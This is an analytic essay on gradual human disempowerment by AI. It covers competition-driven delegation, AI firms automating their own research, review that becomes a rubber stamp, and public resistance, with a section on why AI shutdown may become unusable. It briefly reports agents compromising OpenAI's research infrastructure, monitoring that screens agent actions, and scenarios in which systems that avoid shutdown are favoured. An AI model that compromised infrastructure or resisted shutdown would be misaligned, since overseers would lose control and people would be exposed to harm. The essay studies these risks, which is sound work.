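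Asking people to reflect may not settle whether the influence is legitimate either. Particle.news reports that warnings about possible bias did not meaningfully reduce the writing assistant's effect. Participants may have considered the warning and still found the suggested arguments convincing, in which case the influence was arguably legitimate, or they may have become unable to separate the assistant's reasons from their own.

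A better test would follow people for years, measure their opinions and their skills without AI, and then show each of them exactly how the AI had steered them. For example, a legislator who learned that her AI drafting system had favoured landlords since her first term could go through her votes and mark the ones she would change.

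## Are organisations handing decisions to AI?

A legislator who discovers that her AI drafting system favours landlords can stop using it if she accepts slower work, but a company may be unable to give up its system because rivals that decide faster or more cheaply could drive it out of business. Many of the gradual scenarios depend on this kind of competitive pressure. The argument has three steps, any of which could fail: AI systems come to make some decisions better or more cheaply than people, organisations that keep people in charge of those decisions fall behind, and any remaining human review becomes a formality.

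### How competition could push people out

Suppose employees at two home insurers decide every claim. One insurer buys an AI system to settle claims and cuts its prices. The other loses customers until it does the same. Both keep a few employees to review the largest payouts, but these employees have only minutes for each file and almost always approve the payout.

Whether the system is cheaper depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gets one claim in 100 wrong and each mistake costs the insurer $2,000. An employee can check a claim for $8 and catches half the mistakes. Checking 100 claims then costs $800 and saves $1,000, so the insurer keeps its checkers. If a better system gets only one claim in 200 wrong, checking 100 claims still costs $800 but saves only $500, so the insurer loses $3 per claim by checking. If it stops checking, five customers a day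 still get a wrong decision that no employee reviews.

Courts or regulators could change this result by making mistakes more expensive. If each mistake cost the insurer $5,000, checking 100 claims would save $1,250 and pay for itself again. But a second AI system that caught the same mistakes for a few cents would be cheaper. Liability gives companies a reason to be accurate, but they will keep people to do the checking only as long as people are good at it.

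Making decisions more cheaply also doesn't always win customers. If handling claims makes up 5% of the price of a policy and AI halves that cost, an insurer that uses it can charge 2.5% less. Some people would pay the difference to have a person read their claim, and many never compare prices. The pressure to automate is much stronger in share trading, where decisions are most of the business and the fastest trader often wins. A law requiring human decisions would relieve the pressure on every insurer in a country at once, but if it were badly written, a company could comply by having a person sign off on whatever the AI decided.

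In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, a March post on the forum LessWrong, Ngo (2026) gives a reason to think organisations will delegate more than is good for them. Efficiency brings quick, measurable gains, but economists find it much harder to price autonomy, which Ngo defines roughly as the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others act against you. For example, an insurer that uses AI to settle claims sees its savings every quarter, but may not notice that it can no longer settle them by itself until its software supplier triples the price.

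Ngo's closest example is free trade. American companies moved manufacturing abroad because it was efficient, and Ngo writes that even most US military supply chains now depend on Chinese production. Ngo acknowledges that mutual dependence might make a war less likely, but argues that the United States gave up autonomy while China gained it.

The post says little about how companies use AI, so applying it to insurers extends its argument. Organisations do pay for autonomy when they can imagine needing it, which is why hospitals buy generators. Another of Ngo's examples suggests a limit to competition. Universities, churches and communities such as the Amish can partly ignore commercial pressure, and Ngo thinks this gives them a disproportionate influence on society. Organisations like these could keep people in charge for generations, though they wouldn't stop banks from automating.

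### Finding somebody to hold liable

Liability discourages careless delegation only if courts can connect the harm to a person. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI knocks on his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one authorised the connection.

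Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. Every action would need a digital certificate traceable to the human owners, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Existing law is stricter in one respect, since Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires directors to be natural persons. The A-corp would make it easier to hold owners responsible for careless delegation, but it would remove the need for human directors, so owners would no longer have to pretend that people were running the company. This might be more honest than having a board that approves whatever its software recommends, but it would also give up the board's legal power to refuse.

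### AI companies as a test

AI companies are the obvious place to look for delegation, because they get the best models first, their staff know how to use them, and their rivals are close behind. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October to go public puts AI that helps build its own successors at the core of the business plan, and warns that the company will lose to its rivals without such AI. At least one leading company therefore accepts that the competition argument applies to it.

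Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the same prospectus. Engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or make clear how much of the code goes into use without human changes.

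AI can write a large share of the code without contributing a large share of the progress. A 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later examined Anthropic from the inside. According to Globaia's summary of the review, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup. Most of that came from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

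Anthropic's other figure is closer to a measure of delegation. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research but wasn't fully autonomous in any part of it. "Led" describes how much of a piece of work Claude did, on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude decided what a quarter of the company should do.

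OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. OpenAI nevertheless described people as still central to AI development, according to Udinmwen's TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

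The 46% success rate covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If they kept back tasks they expected agents to fail, the rate for all research tasks of that length would be lower. If they start handing over harder tasks, the rate could stall even while agents improve and people delegate more. Changes in the success rate are therefore a poor guide to whether people are delegating more or less.

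### Doing the work and choosing it

When a researcher asks an AI agent to test whether a new training method works better, she still decides whether the method is worth testing, what counts as better, and what happens next. If an agent makes those choices too, she has delegated the aims of the research as well as the test.

So far the companies have mostly delegated the work of research rather than decisions about its goals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report, from September, found that the use of agents had grown since January in every phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, but that high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents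 wrote. People set the priorities, chose which ideas to pursue and decided whether to release a system. They also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

AI agents can make many decisions while pursuing a goal that people set, as one of Anthropic's experiments shows. The company had a group of Claude agents research how well a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, and the computing cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

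The division between work and aims is also less stable than it looks. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down an unproductive path, and asked several models what to do next from that point. Another model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the suggestions. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. This suggests that models were improving at the small decisions that add up to a research direction. It doesn't show that Claude had better judgement than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

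People can also keep the right to choose while losing the knowledge they need to choose well. Suppose an agent proposes five experiments, runs the one its supervisor picks and writes the summary she uses to pick the next. She chooses the direction each time, but only from the options the agent gives her. An Anthropic employee described something like this on days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is one remark, and the employee evidently noticed the problem, but a supervisor who lost track in this way would end up merely approving the agent's decisions.

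A small number of people hold most of whatever decision-making power humans keep. Mowshowitz notes that a special class of shares lets Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely. An engineer who now directs AI agents may have more influence over her own project than before, but no say in whether the company should be automating research.

### When review becomes a formality

If engineers produce 45 times as much code and spend the same time checking it, code that would have had an hour of checking in 2024 gets 80 seconds. They can use the time they once spent writing code to review it, but the working day is too short to make up the whole difference. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. A company in that position can slow down, check less or have AI do the checking.

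At Anthropic, Claude now reviews every proposed change to the company's code before it goes in. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website, all of which human engineers had let through. That is a good reason to use it, but Claude is then checking code that Claude wrote, and Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes as each other.

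Anthropic staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often during the past year, even on open-ended tasks. Claude may be doing better work, staff may be checking it less closely, or both. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. But a Claude model judges success, and it counts a session as successful only if Claude clearly did the task without needing correction, so weaker supervision could raise the success rate too.

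*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an Anthropic study of its coding tool, found that experienced users still supervised Claude, but in a different way. New users let Claude act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They had switched from approving each step to watching for problems, which gives them real control as long as they can see those problems coming.

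At a larger scale, people can't even watch what agents do. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main research platform at any one time in August, and the company screened every action before an agent carried it out. It screened more than a billion actions that month, or over 370 a second, so software must do nearly all the screening. The screen blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. These figures don't show whether it caught nearly everything a careful person would have stopped or only a small part of it.

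Serious errors can still interrupt the handover of decisions to AI. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training and brought it back with much tighter restrictions. Competition evidently didn't prevent a leading company from shutting down its own agents. But OpenAI was responding to a security breach, and a year of slightly worse research decisions would not raise the same alarm.

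### Other companies and their workers

Software is unusually easy to hand over to AI, because a programmer can run a test and see whether the code works. Even so, according to Tokenfeed's report on Anthropic's study of coding trends in 2026, developers fully delegate between 0% and 20% of their tasks, although AI assists with roughly 60% of their work. About 27% of the AI-assisted work consisted of things nobody would have done otherwise, such as minor fixes, so handing those to AI takes no decision away from anyone.

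How much people delegate also depends on how they access the system. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report found that people who use Claude through its chat window work with it slightly more often than they hand it a whole task. When companies connect Claude to their own software, they mostly hand it whole tasks. This roughly fits the competition argument, since companies build these connections to avoid doing work by hand. But the work may be tasks like sorting invoices, where few people would mind losing the final say.

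An MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. Such a move can increase or reduce an employee's influence. An accountant who directs five AI agents and sends back work she dislikes may have more influence than she had when she prepared the accounts herself. If her manager then gives her 50 agents and measures how quickly she approves their work, she will probably have less influence, even though her job title is the same.

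If companies were replacing people with AI on a large scale, employment should eventually be affected, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to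 AI, which suggests that something other than AI contributed to the decline.

These studies measure jobs, which can change independently of who makes the decisions. The insurer could keep every employee and tell them all to follow the system's recommendation, or it could dismiss half its clerks while its managers made the same decisions as before. The results for young people also matter because, if companies hire fewer beginners, they will have fewer people in fifteen years who learned the work well enough to overrule a machine, a shortage that would not show up in today's headcounts.

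### Laws, benefits, courts and armies

Governments should face less competitive pressure to automate than companies do, because a ministry doesn't go bankrupt if another country's ministry automates first. But they have other reasons to delegate, mainly tight budgets and long queues, and in war they do compete with rivals. Governments also tend to have explicit rules about who may overrule whom, which makes it easier to measure how often anyone does.

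Legislative lawyers in the US Congress still fix the AI drafts that members bring them. Government departments write far more rules than legislatures do, and some want to move faster. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations, and that its top lawyer had told colleagues the rules needed only to be good enough. Officials can rewrite a draft, the public can usually comment on it, and a court can strike it down, but each of these checks depends on somebody understanding why a clause is there. A person who drafts a rule has to think about every clause, whereas an AI draft may reach these checks without any official having done so.

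Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in January 2026 in which private companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the programme, requires a licensed clinician to make any final decision to refuse, and doctors can resubmit a request or appeal. But the companies earn a share of the money their refusals save, so a clinician who often overruled recommendations to refuse would cost her employer money. We would need to know how often clinicians disagree with the AI, and what happens to them when they do, to judge whether they are in charge of these decisions.

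Poland provides a rare figure of that kind, from an older and much simpler system. From 2014, its job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The clerks could have corrected every mistake if the computer was wrong that rarely, but if it was wrong in 10% of cases, they corrected at most one mistake in 17. The higher error rate is much more likely, because people's circumstances are complicated. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

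Courts have better protection, because every case has a side that wants to find a mistake. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors in them. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, the judges explained that an intern in one office and a law clerk in the other had used AI, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. The lawyers could catch these mistakes by looking up the quotations. They would have found it harder to object to a ruling that quoted every case correctly but gave too little weight to one side.

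Private arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing. It drafts the decision, which a human arbitrator must approve before it becomes binding. Both parties must agree to use it, so they can refuse as long as the ordinary procedure remains affordable. If most builders chose the cheaper AI version, contracts might start to require it, and competition would then have left the parties little choice, as it did the second insurer.

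The argument is most worrying for armies, because a commander who waits for approval may lose to one who doesn't. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each strike. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* cited unnamed intelligence officers who said that Israeli officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds approving each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender, mostly to check that the target was a man. According to the same sources, the officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army disputed the account and said analysts had to verify each target independently. If the sources were right, the approvals were a formality, because checking that a target is male doesn't show whether the system has wrongly identified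 him.

### What adoption figures can measure

Most figures measure how much AI is used. They show fairly well that AI can do a growing share of the work in AI companies, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so elsewhere. They offer little evidence on whether organisations that keep people in charge fall behind. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar companies that automated the same decisions to different degrees, and follow them long enough to see which ones lost customers. The companies would have to be similar because a well-run company may be more likely both to adopt AI and to grow.

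Figures on how often people overrule an AI system are more useful, but only if the system's error rate is also known. Organisations could test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some. An insurer, for example, could add 20 wrong decisions to an employee's queue every month. If she caught only two, the company would have little reason to treat her approval as a real check. Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of bags on their screens.

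Measuring who sets the aims is even harder. OpenAI's breakdown by research phase comes closest because it treats deciding as a separate activity, but it measures how much the agents write. A one-line recommendation to cancel a project could redirect a hundred people and matter more than ten thousand lines of code. A better measure would be how often managers follow such recommendations, and whether a different manager would have done something else.

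Outside researchers are beginning to get the access they would need to study this question. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes how groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR chose their own questions and analysed about 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. These conversations show what advice people asked for and sometimes why, but rarely whether anyone later challenged the advice or simply accepted it.

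## Would people notice, resist or reverse the change?

Most gradual scenarios depend on people not resisting, or resisting too late. For example, an insurer whose reviewers approve almost every AI decision might continue this way for decades, or its customers might rebel in the second year. Critics consider the lack of timely resistance the weakest part of these scenarios, because people have often fought, regulated or abandoned technologies that harmed them.

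### A society that pushes back

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, develops this criticism in the most detail. He argues that Kasirzadeh's feedback loops only ever make matters worse, and that the same objection applies to Kulveit and colleagues. For example, when AI replaces workers, the state collects less tax from them and has less reason to listen to them. But job losses also anger voters, who can elect a government that slows automation. Jedlička thinks leaving out such checks turns people into "relatively static onlookers".

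The charge is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who, as Jedlička acknowledges, expect automated police and surveillance to suppress a revolt. But that explains only why a late revolt would fail, because an early one would face a state that still needed human soldiers and taxpayers.

Jedlička starts from the idea that people respond to what they believe is happening, even if they are wrong. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, when a company lays off staff, the reaction depends less on whether AI was the cause than on whom the public blames. Resistance could therefore start long before AI had taken much influence from people. Jedlička calls the extreme case a "social singularity", in which the mere expectation of vastly more capable AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development. The online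 panic of September 2026 similarly began with a researcher's resignation post rather than with anything an AI system had done.

Anger changes little until people organise. Jedlička's examples of mobilisation so far include hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and Hollywood writers' demands for rules on AI in 2023. He concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, but points out that the workers it threatens are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier victims of automation. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry could form a well-funded bloc against them, which he calls "AI-loyalist".

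He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different countries. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. A country that delegated less to AI could preserve skills and show the others what they had lost. This is a good reason to doubt that every country would lose influence in the same way. These differences would protect people less if the cautious countries fell behind and relaxed their rules, as they do in Critch's story.

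Finally, Jedlička cites reactance theory from psychology, which holds that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom try to get it back. An AI system that supervised people closely might therefore provoke defiance. But people also grow attached to machines. In one experiment he cites, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak. So one child in a family might campaign against AI while another defends it.

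Of these mechanisms, attachment and the loyalist bloc would speed the process up, and Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could entrench the existing order for decades. He also warns that societies may have escaped past technological dangers by luck. He thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. His critique is a strong reason to doubt confident predictions of a smooth decline, but a much weaker reason to expect people to win.

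### What the Luddites achieved

Jedlička uses the Luddites and the Swing Riots to show that disruptive technology provokes organised resistance, though he grants that the direct impact was often short-lived. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Farm labourers did the same to threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s.

Resistance made things worse for many Luddites and did not stop the textile industry from mechanising. Parliament made breaking a stocking frame a capital crime, the government sent in troops, and courts hanged some of the rebels and transported others to Australia.

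The Luddites noticed the threat early and knew which machines to blame, but they lacked power over the state because hardly any of them could vote and unions were illegal. Workers in most rich countries can now vote and form unions, which is a reason to expect better results. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right that votes and strikes lose their force once institutions stop needing people, a movement that formed thirty years from now might be closer to the Luddites' position than to the Hollywood writers'.

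### Slow adoption and ordinary regulation

People have more time to respond if AI spreads slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI's largest effects will take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also had large effects. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to change how they work. Electric power existed for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train workers differently.

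Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move carefully.

The essay's adoption figures date from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Two years later Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, so at least one industry changed much faster than factories did. Other industries may still follow the slower pattern. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan published a sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They note that even Derek Thompson,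 who criticises their views on safety, accepts their account of the labour market, with American unemployment below 5% and economic growth about average.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think people can stay in control by approving every action an AI system takes. In line with the competition argument, they predict that such approval would become a formality or that companies requiring it would lose out to less careful rivals. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic stops and actions that people can undo, and expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of control. They think market forces will drive most of it, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. But market forces discourage only the errors that cost the company money. The insurer that saved money by dropping its checkers had a well-controlled system judging by its own accounts, even though five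 customers a day got a wrong decision.

They expect regulation to help where markets fail. American meatpackers, steamboat operators and airlines once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore the cost of accidents. They stopped when the law made companies bear that cost. Public opposition can also stop a technology almost entirely. Nuclear power never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons, and because its accidents harm people nearby, a backlash severely limited it in many countries.

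But Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss social media, where companies put competition for attention ahead of safety and regulators were slow to act, partly because it was hard to prove which harms the products had caused. A gradual loss of influence would resemble that case more than a steamboat explosion. The essay also leaves out military AI and doesn't predict what comes after the decades it describes, though much of the argument for permanent disempowerment is about that later period.

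*AI as Normal Technology* disagrees with the gradual scenarios less than its title suggests. It argues that if AI is normal, concentrated power, a weaker press and democratic decline matter far more than an AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt only that such harms would be existential. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, objects that a transformation can be slow and still be unlike anything before it. Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but they may not use it. The next model won't settle the matter either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled by readers who adopted their view after GPT-5 disappointed them, since one product is a poor reason to change one's mind about decades of history.

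### Fixing problems as they appear

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that a gradual loss of power would give people chances to respond that a sudden one would not. By the time an AI takeover or a coup became obvious, it might be too late to act, and the AIs or plotters would fight back. Researchers could study a gradual loss for years as it happened, with much better AI to help them. If everybody were losing power, everybody would have a strong reason to stop it. Davidson concludes that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

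Regulators have handled some problems after they occurred, without needing to predict them. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in May 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far.

However, that crash happened in a single afternoon, and everyone could see it. A legislator who starts using a drafting system saves time the same week, but her use slightly lowers the chance that somebody in the assembly could write a different bill in ten years. That loss is spread across millions of constituents, none of whom loses enough to complain. If this worries her and she goes back to drafting by hand, she alone gives up the time saved while her colleagues keep using the system. Davidson's argument holds only if some similarly visible event reveals the problem while people can still fix it.

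### Measuring lost influence

No government seems to publish figures on how much influence people have over society, as governments do every month for unemployment. Researchers have proposed several measures but disagree on what to count.

Oberman sets four requirements for a measure of a person's power. It should not depend on assumptions about which goals people have, it should count control but not luck, its lowest and highest values should mean something, and it should show how much power a person has lost. An existing measure called POWER averages how well someone could do across many possible goals. Oberman objects that a researcher first has to decide how likely each goal is. The measure also counts luck as control, because a pensioner would score highly if an AI system gave her many gifts regardless of what she did.

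Another measure, called empowerment, is how much a person's actions affect what happens next. A legislator's vote is worth one bit of information if it alone decides between two laws, and nothing if the same law passes whichever way she votes. This comes close to measuring influence, but it ignores what she cares about, so choosing between two carpets for the chamber would also be worth one bit.

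*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains how people can lose influence even when the same outcomes remain possible. Suppose tenants can still get a rent cap, but only if an AI system decides to propose one, and nothing they do makes that more or less likely. Their empowerment has fallen to zero, but a measure of reachable outcomes would not change, because the cap is still possible.

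Some researchers want AI systems to pursue such a measure. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines human power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proposes systems that increase this power and distribute it fairly among people. The paper does not yet cover people's ability to affect one another's power, which makes up most of a legislator's power. A system that maximised the measure might also exploit its flaws, as the patrol software did with reported burglaries.

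For culture, Sahoo proposes an index with four parts: how much culture people produce, how much of it they select, how much time they spend with each other instead of with AI, and how diverse AI's output is. If AI made 40% of a country's music and 20% of its news, and the two counted equally, the production score would be 0.7. Selection counts as human only if people can overrule the algorithm and are recorded doing so often enough. The Polish job centres would have failed this test, because clerks there hardly ever overruled the computer. But an editor could pass it by rejecting recommendations at random. A high production score also would not show that human songs and articles still changed anyone's mind.

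Researchers have applied very few measures to real behaviour. Sharma and colleagues come closest with their ratings of Claude conversations. Besides the trends in disempowerment potential, they found that the share of rated conversations showing signs of at least moderate user vulnerability had risen to about 4% by November 2025, and that apparent cases of users adopting false beliefs had increased markedly since June. These figures could give an early warning about individuals, but they cover one company's chatbot and do not measure whether an assembly or a ministry still controls its decisions.

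### How a change becomes hard to reverse

People who noticed a loss might still find it hard to undo. Suppose the insurer employs 40 people who can settle a claim without AI, a tenth of them leave each year, and it trains no replacements. After 15 years, about eight remain. The insurer could train more, but only as fast as those eight could teach. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that delegation is reversible only if people keep the knowledge, resources and organisation to work without AI, whatever their formal rights. The argument is plausible, but researchers still need to measure how fast organisations lose that capacity.

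Dependence also makes people less willing to act. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies methods from safety engineering to AI, describes people who recognise that they should take a system offline but refuse to. An insurer may depend on the system for its profits, and a hospital may need it for its daily work. Politicians may have powerful supporters who invested in it. An executive who staked her reputation on the system may find it hard to admit, even to herself, that it has a serious fault.

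These interests can become entrenched over time. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, a July 2025 post written under the guidance of Kulveit, Duvenaud and others, suggests that companies might first oppose a shutdown because of that year's costs, and later oppose it on principle. They could fund research that exaggerates the risks of switching off, much as tobacco companies paid to cast doubt on the risks of smoking. They could also persuade legislators to pass laws that protect their dependence on AI. If AI systems gained a legal right not to be shut down, or a constitution protected that right from amendment, opponents would need far more support to reverse the change.

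The history of railways suggests that lock-in is often a matter of degree. Jedlička points out that politics did much to determine the width of railway tracks, through an 1846 law in Britain and the Union's victory in the American Civil War. The choice has constrained engineers ever since. But American railways had used more than 20 incompatible widths before the war, and their owners were able to convert them because they could afford to and still knew how to lay track.

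### Opinions that come back as evidence

Beliefs could become locked in too. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a loop in which chatbots learn people's opinions, repeat them to other people, and learn again from what those people write.

Suppose 100 residents of a city want to know how much a rent cap reduces rents. Each sees a little evidence, tells a chatbot her estimate, and hears the chatbot's summary of everybody's estimates. She treats the summary as independent evidence, but it includes her estimate, so she counts her evidence twice. The next time she talks to the chatbot, she is more confident. The chatbot includes her more confident estimate in its summary for the others, who then count the same evidence again.

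In the model, the result depends on a single product:

number of users × chatbot's trust in each user × each user's trust in the chatbot

A trust of 1 means treating another's belief as just as reliable as one's own, and a trust of 0 means ignoring it. If the product is 1 or less, all the users eventually reach the right answer. If it is more than 1, they settle confidently on a wrong one. With 100 users and a trust of 0.09 in both directions, the product is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, and the users learn the truth. Raising the trust to 0.11 brings the product to 1.21, and they never do. Above 1, recycled opinion multiplies certainty in every round while fresh evidence only adds a fixed amount, so errors from the first few rounds outweigh everything the users learn later.

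Whether the threshold is as low as it looks depends on how the chatbot distributes its trust among users. If it divided one unit of trust equally among them, the product would equal each user's trust in the chatbot, and people would become locked in only if they trusted it more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking, and knowledge that AI systems gain independently of people, would pull beliefs back towards the truth, but they leave open whether that pull would be strong enough to prevent lock-in.

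Researchers tested the idea in a simulation, with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model playing people who argued about topics such as population decline. The simulated people consulted an authority that knew only what they themselves believed. On all four topics, their opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. Real people might behave differently, since the simulated ones had no outside evidence and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority.

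The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 840,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers tracked the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence early and do not know what caused the drops. Users may also have raised a narrower range of ideas without agreeing more about any of them.

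### An off switch that nobody can use

A common answer to these worries is that people can turn AI systems off. Often they can. OpenAI turned off its training service in July 2026. In that case, the danger was obvious, a single company owned the system, and no hospital depended on it.

Sienicki and Sienicki explain that switching AI off works if people can spot the danger in time, find the parts responsible, and stop them without causing something worse. Gradual change undermines all three conditions because no particular day looks like an emergency, many systems contribute, and essential services come to rely on them. *Can't we just unplug it?* points out that software engineers consider a single point of failure a devastating flaw in a design. They add backups so that no single fault can stop the service, but this also prevents people from stopping it by unplugging one part.

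*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* takes the argument furthest by assuming that developers know how to build even powerful AI systems that shut down when asked and don't try to prevent it. Companies may still not build every system that way, and in some of the paper's scenarios competition gradually favours systems that avoid being shut down. But people could be unable to shut down even an obedient system, because doing so would wreck services they need to live, or because any organisation that did it would lose to those that didn't. They might also choose to give up the ability to shut systems down, for instance because they had come to think of them as friends or as beings with rights.

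Suppose two insurers regret having handed everything to AI. If both switched it off, they would work more slowly but keep their customers, whereas an insurer that switched off alone would lose its customers to the other. Neither starts, because each would do best by waiting for its rival to switch off, taking the rival's customers, and only then switching off its own system.

Davidson would reply that leaders who deal with each other repeatedly can punish anyone who cheats. This depends on whether the insurer that goes first survives. If it loses a tenth of its customers and can win them back, each company can take a small step and see whether the other follows before taking another. If it goes bankrupt within a month, it can't punish the other company for not following. Within one country, a law could bind both companies on the same day, but no legislature can do the same for countries.

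A commenter on the post objected that this is nothing new. Most citizens of a democracy could want a particular data centre closed today and still fail to close it, because laws protect its owner. That is true, and some of those protections are valuable. But a large and determined majority can usually change the law within a few years, and closing the data centre would not cut off the country's electricity or food. The unusable switch is a worse problem because the shutdown would be unbearable even if the majority won the vote.

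Organisations can partly control how hard it is to switch off an AI system. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backups, staff who keep their skills, and tested transition plans. A hospital that practises working on paper every year can manage without its system, so its supplier has reason to take a threat to switch it off seriously. But practice costs money every year, and competitors that skip it will look more efficient until they have to work without their own systems.

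### What governments and companies did in 2026

People were trying to control advanced AI in 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress to regulate the most advanced systems. Each would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do less and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harmed third parties through unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

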